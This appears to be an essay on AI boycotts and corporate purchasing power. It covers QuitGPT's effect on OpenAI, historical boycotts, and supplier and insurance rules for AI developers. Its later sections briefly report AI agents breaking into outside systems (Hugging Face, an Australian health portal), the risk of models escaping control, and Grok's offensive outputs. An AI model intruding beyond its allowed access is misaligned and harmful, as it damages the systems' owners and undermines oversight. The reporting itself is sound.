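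QuitGPT's organisers say that uninstalls increased by "almost 600%" after the Pentagon deal. That is about twice Sensor Tower's figure for the first day, though the organisers may have used a different period or baseline. Sensor Tower also found that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). Some of that increase is unrelated to the boycott, because an app that has gained hundreds of millions of users will lose more of them in any month. The smaller increase in April suggests that the protest was fading.

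### How much money OpenAI lost

At $20 a month, the price of the standard paid plan, the organisers' estimate of 200,000 subscribers comes to $48 million a year. That is 0.16% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue that OpenAI was aiming for in 2026. In the third quarter, OpenAI took in $48 million in less than half a day.

*How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) considers a more drastic case, in which 10 million people leave. If 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions, worth $10 million a month or $120 million a year. Alberto calls this a rounding error and puts it at 0.33% of the revenue target, though it is 0.4%.

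OpenAI would have lost only 1% of its revenue target if 1.25 million subscribers had left and stayed away for a year. To lose 5%, it would have had to lose 6.25 million, about an eighth of the roughly 50 million paying subscribers it had in March. Investors might well have noticed that many departures, especially if they had happened within a month or two.

Alberto also mentions a much higher threshold from a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which small groups abandoned an agreed convention once about 25% of their members pushed for a different one. A quarter of ChatGPT's users at the time would have been 225 million people. Alberto concedes that the experiment studied social norms, not products. The comparison is a poor one because members of Centola's groups gained by agreeing with each other, whereas someone can switch to Claude while everybody else stays with ChatGPT.

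Total revenue may also be the wrong comparison, because QuitGPT was not trying to close OpenAI down. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of its main targets in March was a Pentagon contract worth $200 million. About 830,000 subscribers together pay that much in a year. If those who left stayed away, the organisers' estimate implies that the boycott cost OpenAI nearly a quarter of the contract's value in its first year. If OpenAI weighed only these two sums, it would have to take the boycott somewhat seriously. But it presumably also wanted the government's goodwill and later defence work, which could be worth far more than the first contract.

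The organisers also say that the cancellations reduced OpenAI's market capitalisation by $1.5 billion. Market capitalisation is the total price of a company's shares on the stock market, and OpenAI was not listed, so it had none. Private investors value the company only occasionally, when they buy shares from it or from its staff.

The organisers did not explain how they reached $1.5 billion, but it is about 31 times the $48 million in lost annual subscriptions. In autumn 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, also about 31 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The claim therefore makes some sense as an estimate of what investors would pay for that much extra revenue, provided the subscribers never came back. Nobody observed such a loss, and even on these assumptions it would be little more than a thousandth of the company's value.

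### Why OpenAI revised the Pentagon deal

OpenAI published stricter terms on surveillance three days after it announced the Pentagon deal, while customers were leaving. Altman admitted that he had rushed the announcement and communicated it poorly, but continued to defend working with the Pentagon.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains both the original wording and the additions. The original ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so it seemed to permit monitoring with some constraints. It also did not mention information that anyone can buy, such as location records from data brokers. The additions address both points.

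The Pentagon kept its right to use the system for "all lawful purposes". The contract still bars OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. QuitGPT got part of what it wanted on surveillance but nothing on weapons. In May its organisers were still demanding that the executives stop donating.

Doubts remained even about the new surveillance terms, which the two sides had not formally signed when Axios first reported them. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled statements that week raised further questions about how willing it was to do the government's bidding.

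Customers may have helped bring about the revision. Uninstalls jumped on the Saturday, and by Monday Altman had gone back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations, to rework the contract. Axios attributed the change to a "widespread backlash", which includes customers as well as other critics.

The evidence about OpenAI's staff is more specific. According to SFist (2026), Altman wrote his admission as a message to employees before he shared it publicly, and he called a company-wide meeting about their concerns. Noam Brown, a prominent OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the original wording left too many questions open about new kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible.

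The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* gives most of the credit to leaks. Altman had said he was trying to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. But The New York Times reported that weekend that he had contacted Michael one day after the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and that the two had agreed on a framework within 24 hours. The report made OpenAI look as if it had been competing for the contract while Anthropic was still negotiating.

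Staff, journalists and outside critics probably had more influence than customers on what the revision contained. Altman could infer from cancelled subscriptions that people were angry, but not that the contract had failed to mention data brokers. Somebody had to read the clauses and point out the omission, which is the advantage of voice over exit. The customers may have made him act faster. QuitGPT's demonstration did not influence the revision, because it took place on Tuesday, the day after OpenAI published the new terms.

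### The move to Claude

Claude gained many users that weekend. It rose from 124th among free apps in Apple's US store on 28 January to first on 28 February. Its US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and by a further 51% on the Saturday. Lee reported that Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time on 2 March, although ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger.

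Much of Claude's growth had other causes. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from another analytics firm, says Claude had been rising steadily since late January, largely because of a better product and advertising. Anthropic had run Super Bowl advertisements that mocked the introduction of ads in ChatGPT. According to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026), new paid subscriptions grew fastest from late January through February, so most of that growth came before anyone could boycott OpenAI over its Pentagon deal. However, Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon had begun by then and may itself have attracted customers.

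Apptopia's next brief covers March, the first full month after the deal. Claude's daily users in the US rose by 167%, and its share of daily users among the top seven chatbot apps went from roughly 4% to 10%. ChatGPT's share fell by 3.3 points, from 42% to 38.7%. But it had already fallen from 57% to 42% in the six months to February, an average of 2.5 points a month, so the fall in March was less than one point larger than the average monthly fall before the boycott.

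Nobody seems to have tracked whether the people who switched that weekend stayed with Claude, so the evidence is indirect. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported data from the card-data firm Indagari showing that the number of US consumers paying for Claude rose by about 75% between January and mid-May, and kept rising after the spike in March. EMARKETER cites earlier Indagari data in which paid subscriptions had already more than doubled, so the two analyses must have measured somewhat different things. ChatGPT was still better at keeping new users, though its lead was shrinking.

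YipitData also looked at 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December. Six months later, 24.7% of them paid only for Claude and 5.0% only for ChatGPT. But these customers had started paying for Claude before the boycott began, and YipitData did not ask why they cancelled either subscription.

Surveys of the whole population suggest a smaller shift than the app rankings do. Epoch AI found that the share of American adults who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. Each wave included fewer than a hundred Claude users, and Epoch AI warns that it cannot link the rise to any particular event from its data. The first wave also started after the weekend of the surge, so the surveys probably missed some of the increase.

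### Later users and revenue

The boycott does not seem to have done ChatGPT lasting damage. In early February, 36% of American adults had used it in the past week, and by mid-May 43% had, according to Edison Research surveys reported by PPC Land (2026). Over the same period, Claude rose from 4% to 9%, and Gemini, which had no part in the February dispute, gained the most, from 25% to 38%. Many people evidently added a second chatbot without giving up the first.

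Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) shows how quickly the whole market was expanding, so ChatGPT could lose customers to a boycott and still grow. Its weekly users worldwide rose from about 900 million in March to 1.2 billion in the autumn, and its paying subscribers from roughly 50 million to more than 100 million. These totals rule out a mass departure, but a loss of 200,000 subscribers would not be visible in them, so they are little help in judging whether the organisers' estimate is right.

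The Wall Street Journal reported in April that OpenAI had missed internal targets for users and revenue. OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, before QuitGPT existed.

OpenAI's annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion in October and November 2026, the same newspaper reported. The boycott probably didn't cause this pause, which came more than six months after the wave of cancellations and followed a quarter in which revenue grew by nearly 50%. Competition for business customers could have cost OpenAI far more than the boycott did. Even before the Pentagon deal, Anthropic had about a third of the business market and OpenAI a quarter, according to a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, cited by Fortune (2026).

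## When do consumer boycotts work?

OpenAI tightened its Pentagon contract within days, although the QuitGPT boycott had barely reduced its revenue. Companies often give in to boycotts that cost them few sales, while some of the boycotts that cost the most sales won no specific concessions.

### How often companies give in

The psychologist Monroe Friedman published one of the first counts of successful boycotts in a 1985 article. He looked at 90 boycotts in the United States between 1970 and 1980 and judged that 24 of them, about 27%, had achieved at least part of their aims. He later documented how campaigners had moved from trying to cut a company's sales to trying to get their criticism into the news.

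Brayden King, who teaches at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, has produced the most cited research since. His paper *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examined boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 firms in the sample, 53 (37%) conceded, according to a summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Kellogg has put the success rate at about 25% of 133 boycotts. The rates may differ partly because the first counts firms and the second counts boycotts, some of which targeted several firms.

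The success rate includes partial victories and some that cost the company very little. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed the company's logo in gold on a Black man's tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. Dropping an advertisement costs a carmaker far less than giving up a military contract would cost an AI company.

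Finding boycotts through newspapers also inflates the measured success rate, because it misses the boycotts that newspapers ignored. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, acknowledges this omission but argues that an unnoticed boycott has little chance of disrupting anything. That is a fair defence for a study of which publicised boycotts win, but somebody about to start a boycott doesn't know whether newspapers will cover it, and so should expect a lower chance of success. The sample also leaves out companies that gave in to a private threat before anyone announced a boycott, which lowers the measured rate, though probably by less.

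### News coverage and reputation

King (2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of news coverage. Coverage made more difference if the company's reputation had recently fallen, whereas an earlier fall in its sales had no significant effect. King interprets this as evidence that managers worry more about reputation than revenue. However, the test used sales from before the boycott, not sales lost to it. Journalists may also prefer to cover boycotts that already look likely to succeed, in which case coverage would partly predict success without causing it.

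In the data for King's 2011 study, even the most heavily covered boycott received no more than six further articles from the five newspapers in the six months after its announcement. QuitGPT received far more attention, so it lies well outside the range King studied.

The 2011 study measured the effect on share prices. King used the 239 days before each boycott to estimate how a company's shares normally moved with the market, and then calculated an "abnormal return":

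abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

A share's abnormal return is its actual return minus the return expected given how the market moved. The expected return is based on the share's average return when the market does not move and how strongly the share follows the market. Adding the abnormal returns for the day a boycott is announced and the next day gives investors' first reaction. The Kellogg School of Management reports that shares fell by an average of 0.5% when campaigners announced a boycott, and by 0.7% for each day of later national coverage. Demonstrations and celebrity supporters brought more coverage but had no direct effect on the share price.

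OpenAI's shares aren't listed, so a boycott can't lower their price on the stock market. If they were listed, a fall of half a percent would take more than $6 billion off the company's $1.25 trillion valuation, far more than QuitGPT's cancellations could have cost it in a year. Even then, a small drop in price would matter to managers only if it lasted or if investors complained.

Protests in general have a similar effect on shares. Across 342 protests that The New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990, the target's shares fell by an average of about 1% over the 26 days around the protest. The fall was only 0.4% after excluding cases in which other important company news came out at the same time. Protests about workers or consumers did more damage, but those with a boycott did no more damage than those without one. Companies that had already received a lot of press coverage lost less,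 perhaps because investors knew their faults. Protests may therefore have less effect on investors in OpenAI, which is probably one of the most written-about companies in the world.

Companies can also respond to bad publicity without conceding. McDonnell and King describe how boycotted firms advertise their good works, which makes the accusation less prominent without the firm having to admit that the protesters have a point. An AI company might, for example, answer a boycott over weapons by announcing a grant for schools.

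Research has found that companies tend to cut their campaign contributions after a boycott, and that politicians return a larger share of the contributions they receive from them. But QuitGPT's demand about political donations concerned money that executives gave personally, which they can keep giving whatever the company decides.

### Why Goya recovered and Bud Light did not

In July 2020 Robert Unanue, the chief executive of Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Goya sells beans, seasonings and other Latin American foods, and its customers lean Democratic. Calls for a boycott spread quickly, and Trump's supporters answered with a "buycott", buying Goya products to show their approval.

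*Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) used household purchase records to measure how the boycott and buycott affected Goya's sales. Posts and news stories about the boycott far outnumbered those about the buycott, yet sales rose by 22% overall and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. The increase disappeared within three weeks. Latino shoppers, Goya's core customers, did not significantly reduce their purchases.

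In *Comment on “Frontiers”*, Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023) warn against generalising from the Goya case. Goya had announced a large food donation at the same event, and Trump and his daughter Ivanka posed with its products, which amounted to free celebrity advertising. They also argue that sales may be the wrong measure, because the boycotters wanted the board to discipline Unanue, and it voted to censure him less than six months later. But the censure came just after he had publicly disputed the result of the 2020 election, so the boycott can't be given much credit for it.

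By contrast, sales of Bud Light, then the best-selling beer in the United States, fell sharply after a boycott. In April 2023 the brand sent personalised cans to Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, who promoted the beer online, and conservatives called for a boycott. Harvard Business Review's *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (2024) analysed purchases by a panel of 150,000 households and found that sales over the next three months were about 28% lower than in the same months of earlier years. In the last quarter of 2023 they were down by 32%.

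The economist Aljoscha Janssen studied 585 households that had regularly bought Bud Light (summarised in Sex, Drugs and Economics, *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases*, 2026). After the boycott began, they cut their purchases of it by 34% to 37% compared with similar households, and replaced roughly half of the missing volume with other beer. Bud Light's share of beer sales in US shops fell from above 10% in February 2023 to 6.5% in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Its owner, Anheuser-Busch InBev, lost less than this suggests, because it also owns Michelob Ultra, which had overtaken Bud Light by then.

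Mittal (2023) attributes the decline to a mediocre product and years of poor management rather than to the boycott. Those problems do not explain why sales dropped so suddenly in April 2023, but they may help explain why customers who had tried something else saw no reason to return.

Boycotts tend to work better when the product is easy to replace. Many drinkers cannot tell Bud Light from Coors Light or Miller Lite in a blind tasting, so boycotting it required little sacrifice. Jura Liaukonyte said in MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023) that the Goya boycott worked better against beans, which other brands also sell, than against the company's adobo seasoning.

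**Visibility.** Self-described social drinkers were more likely to abandon Bud Light than people who mostly drank in private. Friends can see which beer someone orders in a bar, but few people see which brand of beans went into a stew.

A boycott's effect can depend on the customers' politics. Goya offended many of its customers but delighted people who had rarely bought its products. Bud Light's drinkers were close to the political centre as a group, so the brand had many conservative customers to lose. It then lost some liberals' sympathy too, because it did little to defend Mulvaney.

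Shops prolonged the damage to Bud Light by giving some of its shelf space to other beers as its sales fell, so it also lost customers who had never joined the boycott. The decline in Democratic counties, which had been smaller at first, then moved closer to the decline in Republican ones.

The Bud Light boycott's gains are harder to judge because its supporters had no agreed list of demands. The company did put the responsible managers on leave and return to more traditional advertising. Other brands became more cautious about similar promotions, which many of the boycotters probably wanted.

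The 2003 American boycott of French wine had even less chance of winning a concession. Americans were protesting the French government's opposition to the invasion of Iraq, and winegrowers couldn't change that policy. Chavis and Leslie estimate in *Consumer Boycotts* (2006) that weekly sales fell by 26% at the worst point and by 13% over six months.

### Recent evidence from many companies

Case studies favour unusual boycotts, since few researchers would study one that nobody joined. The accounting researcher Danye Wang instead used card payments and shop visits to examine more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. Consumer pressure rarely succeeded, according to Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*. Shopping habits were hard to change, and Wang thinks shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power over a company.

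An April 2026 working paper by the economist Jacob Conway is more favourable to consumers. Fettig (2026), in *Consuming Values*, summarises its finding that consumers' responses to companies' stances on social questions are "genuine and financially meaningful", but vary widely with how well a stance fits the views of the firm's customers. Both researchers could be right, because if some customers leave in anger while others buy more in approval, as with Goya, total sales may hardly move even though many people have changed what they buy.

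### Nestlé and infant formula

The best-known long boycott began over how Nestlé sold powdered baby milk in poor countries. Many mothers there had only dirty water to mix it with, or diluted it to make it last, and their babies fell ill. Critics accused the company of drawing mothers away from breastfeeding with free samples and saleswomen dressed as nurses. In 1974 the British charity War on Want published the pamphlet *The Baby Killer*. A Swiss group translated it under the title "Nestlé Kills Babies", and Nestlé sued. The company won in 1976, but the judge imposed only small fines and told it to rethink its marketing, so the case brought Nestlé far more bad publicity than the pamphlet had.

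In July 1977 a new American group, the Infant Formula Action Coalition (INFACT), called for a boycott of Nestlé until it stopped promoting infant formula. Nestlé sold no infant formula in the United States at the time, so supporters stopped buying its coffee and chocolate instead. Churches joined and kept the campaign going for years. At a Senate hearing in 1978, a Nestlé executive described the boycott as an attack on the free world's economic system, and the remark was poorly received.

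In 1981 the World Health Organization's member states voted 118 to 1 to adopt a code on marketing breast-milk substitutes, with only the United States against. This made the campaigners' demand much more precise, because they could now ask Nestlé to obey a published set of rules. In 1982 Nestlé told its staff to follow the code and set up a commission under Edmund Muskie, a former US secretary of state, to investigate complaints.

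The remaining dispute was over how to interpret the code. In January 1984 the two sides settled four points: free supplies to hospitals, gifts to health workers, warnings on labels, and the content of educational material. Campaigners suspended the boycott and formally ended it that October. In 1988 they started another, complaining that Nestlé was still giving hospitals too much free formula.

This was a real concession on the company's main practices, but consumers did not win it alone. The lawsuit, the hearing and the code also put pressure on Nestlé. There is no good public evidence that the company lost a large share of its sales. The boycott probably contributed by giving Nestlé a reason to negotiate details with its critics after governments had agreed on the rules.

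### General Electric and nuclear weapons

INFACT next turned to nuclear weapons, and in June 1986 it launched a boycott of General Electric (GE), which made components for nuclear bombs as well as light bulbs and refrigerators. INFACT wanted GE to leave the nuclear weapons business and stop promoting it. The group asked households to buy other companies' bulbs and urged hospitals to buy scanners from other manufacturers. In March 1992 *Deadly Deception*, a film INFACT had produced about GE's nuclear work, won an Academy Award, and the director used the acceptance speech to urge people to boycott GE.

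That November GE agreed to sell its aerospace division to the defence company Martin Marietta for about $3 billion. Martin Marietta had already taken over GE's bomb-component plant in Florida. INFACT declared victory and ended the boycott in 1993.

INFACT got what it had asked for, but the boycott was probably not the main cause. The Cold War had ended, the Pentagon was buying less, and GE's chief executive, Jack Welch, was known for selling businesses that could not lead their markets. Ford sold its aerospace business in 1990 and IBM agreed to sell its federal systems division in 1993, neither under a boycott of this kind. GE kept its profitable military jet engine business and took part of the payment in Martin Marietta shares.

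The boycott may still have made GE's nuclear work less attractive to keep, since that work earned little compared with the appliance and scanner sales the boycott put at risk. But the sale did not reduce the number of weapons, because Martin Marietta took over the work.

### How chatbots compare

Chatbots are at least as easy to replace as light beer, and people can try an alternative for free. Most other conditions are less favorable to a boycott. An office worker can't easily tell which chatbot a colleague used to write an email. People can post pictures of their cancelled subscriptions, but nobody sees who stays or who subscribes again a month later. Liaukonyte's team found that a second boycott they studied followed much the same course as Goya's, peaking and fading within two to three weeks, with no lasting effect on sales or account sign-ups.

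Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and many people use whatever chatbot their employer has bought. Campaigners would have to persuade those employers, as INFACT tried to do with hospitals. An app also has no shelf space to lose. The closest equivalent is its place in the download rankings, but an app that slips from first place is still available to anyone who searches for it. Bud Light's market was also stagnant, whereas ChatGPT's is growing fast.

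ChatGPT also has customers of every political persuasion, so it is vulnerable to anger from any side. If OpenAI had refused to work with the Pentagon, some of the president's supporters might have organised a boycott of their own, while others might have left Claude for the same reason.

Damaging a company's reputation therefore looks more promising, and AI companies attract plenty of news coverage. But in 2017 King wondered, in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, whether boycotts had become so common that companies might do better to wait for the coverage to fade. Nestlé could not wait out its boycott because churches and a permanent organisation kept raising the subject. QuitGPT had faded from the news within months.

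Nestlé's critics could also point to an international code, and Muskie's commission could investigate breaches of it. A boycott over AI safety would be more likely to win something lasting if it asked a company to follow a published standard and let outsiders check whether it did. But the Nestlé boycott took six and a half years to win a settlement about marketing, and an AI campaign that slow could end in an agreement about models that nobody uses any more.

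## Can business customers make AI developers safer?

People who dislike how an AI company behaves can cancel a subscription, but a bank that spends millions of dollars a year on AI can refuse to sign a contract until the developer meets its conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic both depend heavily on business customers, so they have good reason to listen. So far, businesses have mostly used this power to protect their own data and operations.

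### How a buyer imposes terms

A large company usually first sends a potential supplier a questionnaire about where it stores data, who can see it and how it tests its products. It may then ask for proof, such as an auditor's report or a certificate. The contract turns the answers into duties, for instance to report a security breach within a fixed time or to let the customer inspect records. If the supplier breaks the contract, the customer can claim damages or leave.

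Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) covers suppliers that develop AI systems, such as large language models, for the company's use. Every year these suppliers must declare that they meet Microsoft's requirements. An independent assessor must also confirm that they meet the section on AI, unless they hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The assessor's letter cannot list any unmet requirements, so suppliers must fix problems before submitting it.

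A supplier that takes more than 90 days to complete its declaration gets a "red" status, and Microsoft cannot process new orders from it until the status is green again. The same can happen to a supplier that ignores questions about a data breach. A penalty that applies automatically is stronger than one that depends on a manager being willing to upset a useful supplier. But the supplier chooses and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. Very large suppliers can also often negotiate their own terms, so OpenAI may not face quite the same rules as a small software firm.

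### What buyers ask about

The AI section of Microsoft's supplier rules covers topics such as risk assessment, disclosure of a system's intended uses and monitoring after deployment. In March 2026 Microsoft dropped a requirement that suppliers red-team their AI systems (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses) and fix what they find before deployment. *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), a guide by the audit firm Schellman, lists this among several removals and also notes a new ban on certain uses of AI. Schellman regards the update as mostly a consolidation, and Microsoft can still ask for such tests in individual contracts. But the general rules no longer require one of the few tests that can reveal how a model behaves when someone tries to make it misbehave.

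In an earlier version of the requirements, from October 2024, Microsoft called a use of AI "sensitive" if it could foreseeably affect an individual, for example by damaging the person's legal position or causing an injury. That definition suits software that screens job applicants but barely addresses the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar gap. To be certified, a company must show an auditor a working process for identifying AI risks, assigning responsibility for them and reviewing the results, but the standard does not specify how dangerous a model may be before the company must stop training it. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* reports that corporate buyers increasingly ask for the certificate and that Anthropic and OpenAI both have one. Bright Defense sells compliance services, so it has an interest in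 describing demand as strong. In 2026, models from both developers broke into outside systems during tests. The certificate was unlikely to prevent this because it covers management procedures.

In October 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security standards, opened a public registry where AI suppliers can post answers to a standard questionnaire, so that each customer need not send its own (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). The registry has two levels, and the higher one also requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification and a score from an automated checker. Anthropic and Microsoft were among the first to submit answers, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026), which adds that the existing controls do not yet fully address the worst risks. The Cloud Security Alliance's post *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* describes data leaks, bias,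 declining accuracy and misuse as the risks that organisations already manage, and contrasts them with loss of human oversight.

AI developers give way on issues their customers care about. In March 2023, after criticism from customers, OpenAI stopped training its models by default on data that businesses sent through its API. That spring, Samsung and other companies restricted the use of ChatGPT because they feared leaks. In August, OpenAI launched a business version that also excluded customers' data from training by default.

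Buyers have much less reason to bargain over catastrophic risks. A bank pays for a leak of its customers' records, but the harm from an AI that escaped human control would fall on everybody. One bank's strict contract would also do little to prevent such an escape if the developer had thousands of other customers. The bank would bear the whole cost of insisting on the contract and get a tiny share of the benefit. This is another case of Olson's collective action problem.

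### Insurers' conditions

Insurers should care more about harm to outsiders, because liability insurance pays for it. In the nineteenth century, American insurers inspected the steam boilers they covered, and an owner who ignored the inspector could lose the policy. An AI insurer could similarly refuse to cover a developer whose test environments were insecure.

So far, many insurers have preferred to avoid covering AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. These exclusions may make buyers more careful, since a company that loses its ordinary cover has to bear the risk itself or find a special policy.

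The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, sells such policies for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It requires an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, and repeated technical tests. Most of the standard concerns leaks, wrong answers and unauthorised actions, but one part calls for safeguards against helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, which is unusually close to what safety campaigners want. However, the standard is aimed mainly at companies that build products on other developers' models and have no say in how those developers train or test the models.

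Insurance also works badly for the largest losses. An insurer pays a claim only up to the policy's limit, and a developer cannot pay more than it owns. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks. Losses from a single large cyberattack could exceed that. Insurers could therefore push developers to prevent moderately expensive accidents but have little financial reason to worry about a catastrophe.

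### What buyers did after the 2026 incidents

The break-ins of 2026 gave business customers a reason to reconsider their suppliers. More disclosures followed OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian health statistics portal and unexpected activity on US government websites.

Several large and mid-sized American banks responded by restricting their own AI agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). The banks limited how long agents could work, blocked their access to passwords and separated them from critical systems. The banks also planned how to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down. One unnamed source told Reuters that the Hugging Face incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption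 of the latest models.

If that source is right, developers may have lost some sales or waited longer for them, which would be the best evidence so far that a safety failure cost them business. But the source's claim is one person's impression, with no figures. The restrictions also protect the banks without requiring OpenAI to test its models more safely.

Other firms seem to have reacted in much the same way. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reported in September that fear of rogue agents was leading companies to limit the agents' autonomy. Executives interviewed for Alspach's *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (2026) warned businesses not to rely on a developer's built-in safeguards. But they thought the incidents might not apply directly to companies that do not test frontier models' hacking abilities,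 which may be why so few customers treated the incidents as a reason to leave.

*Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* (Tredger, 2026) reports that security professionals said enthusiasm for agents had not fallen. Many of them work for companies that sell protection against agents, so they benefit if businesses keep using agents. But OpenAI's accounts are consistent with what they said. Its revenue grew fast in the quarter of the Hugging Face breach and did not stall until October. No large company appears to have announced that it was dropping OpenAI or Anthropic over the break-ins.

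A clearer case of delay involves Grok, xAI's chatbot, which praised Hitler in public posts in July 2025. Microsoft, which offers other developers' models through its cloud service, was then preparing to add the new Grok 4. The Verge reported that Microsoft grew cautious, ran more safety tests and at first let only selected customers try the model. Grok 4 became generally available at the end of September, with Microsoft's own content filters. Microsoft thus delayed the model for some weeks because its behaviour could embarrass a distributor.

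When Grok produced sexualised images of real people the following winter, US senators asked Apple and Google to remove it from their app stores. Both companies kept it, and xAI restricted the feature after regulators in several countries intervened.

Price and performance seem to matter far more to most buyers. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It found that both start-ups and large firms were adopting the models because they work well and are cheap and easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs consider the trend a security risk that would take years to reverse, and want to bar the models from federal contract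 work and sensitive infrastructure.

The chairs have a political interest in presenting Chinese technology as a threat, but the companies' motives are easy to believe. An open-weight model can even look safer to a buyer such as a bank, which can run it on its own servers without sending data to anyone. But the developer of a downloaded model may have no contract with the user, and so no duty to report an incident. If meeting stricter safety terms made American labs more expensive, some of their customers would probably switch to these models.

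### Eggs, tomatoes and timber

Food and timber companies did not demand better treatment of hens, farm workers or forests either until campaigners forced them to by threatening their brands. The companies then used their purchasing power to put pressure on suppliers the public had never heard of.

**Cage-free eggs.** In September 2015 McDonald's promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens for its American and Canadian restaurants within ten years. Animal advocacy groups had spent years pressing food companies for such pledges, often by offering a private deal first and threatening a public campaign if the company refused. More than 200 American companies had made similar promises by the end of 2016. McDonald's finished the change in the United States in early 2024, ahead of its deadline.

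The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups that campaign for cage-free pledges, reports that companies worldwide have kept about nine in ten of the pledges due by the end of 2024. The figure isn't weighted by egg volume, so a small restaurant chain counts as much as a large supermarket chain. Among the biggest American grocers, Kroger weakened its pledge and Walmart warned that it would probably miss its 2025 deadline.

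The share of American laying hens kept outside cages rose from roughly 10% in 2015 to about 40% in 2024. In a flock of around 300 million, that is about 90 million more cage-free hens at any one time. The pledges account for only part of the increase, because California, Massachusetts and several other states also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. But the pledges and the laws reinforced each other, since farmers who had already rebuilt their barns for McDonald's had less reason to fight the laws.

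**Florida tomatoes.** The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, an organisation of Florida farm workers, wanted higher pay and an end to abuses that included forced labour. Growers resisted, so the workers turned to the restaurant chains that bought the tomatoes. They boycotted Taco Bell from 2001 until 2005, when its parent company agreed to pay an extra penny per pound to the pickers. McDonald's, Burger King and others followed. In 2010 the association representing more than 90% of Florida's tomato growers accepted the terms, which became the Fair Food Program.

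Each participating buyer signs a binding agreement to stop buying from any grower suspended for breaking the code of conduct. A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, inspects farms, interviews a large share of the workers and runs a 24-hour complaint line. Workers can notice problems that an inspector would miss on a short visit, and growers cannot retaliate against them without risking the loss of their biggest customers. The programme has become a widely cited example of enforcement that works. However, Wendy's refused to join and moved its tomato purchases to Mexico. This displacement took business from Florida growers without helping any worker.

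**Old-growth timber.** In the late 1990s the Rainforest Action Network led protests against Home Depot, then the world's largest lumber retailer. Activists used store intercoms to tell shoppers which aisle held wood from the rainforest. In August 1999 the company promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and to prefer certified timber. Its main competitor, Lowe's, made a similar promise a year later.

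Home Depot could refer to the Forest Stewardship Council, which already had rules for well-managed forests and accredited inspectors to check them. The company reported that its sales of certified wood grew about tenfold within a few years, from a very low base. This made certification more attractive to loggers. It is less clear how much forest it saved, because a logger who lost Home Depot's business could sell to buyers who didn't ask where the wood came from.

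In all three industries, a handful of well-known companies bought enough to influence their suppliers and worried more about their reputations than the suppliers did. The demands were also specific. It is easy to tell whether a barn has cages, and a buyer that misses a published deadline has clearly broken its promise. The Florida programme had the strictest monitoring and the only automatic penalty for suppliers, while the egg pledges depended on advocates to track companies' progress and embarrass those that fell behind.

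### The advertisers' boycott of Facebook

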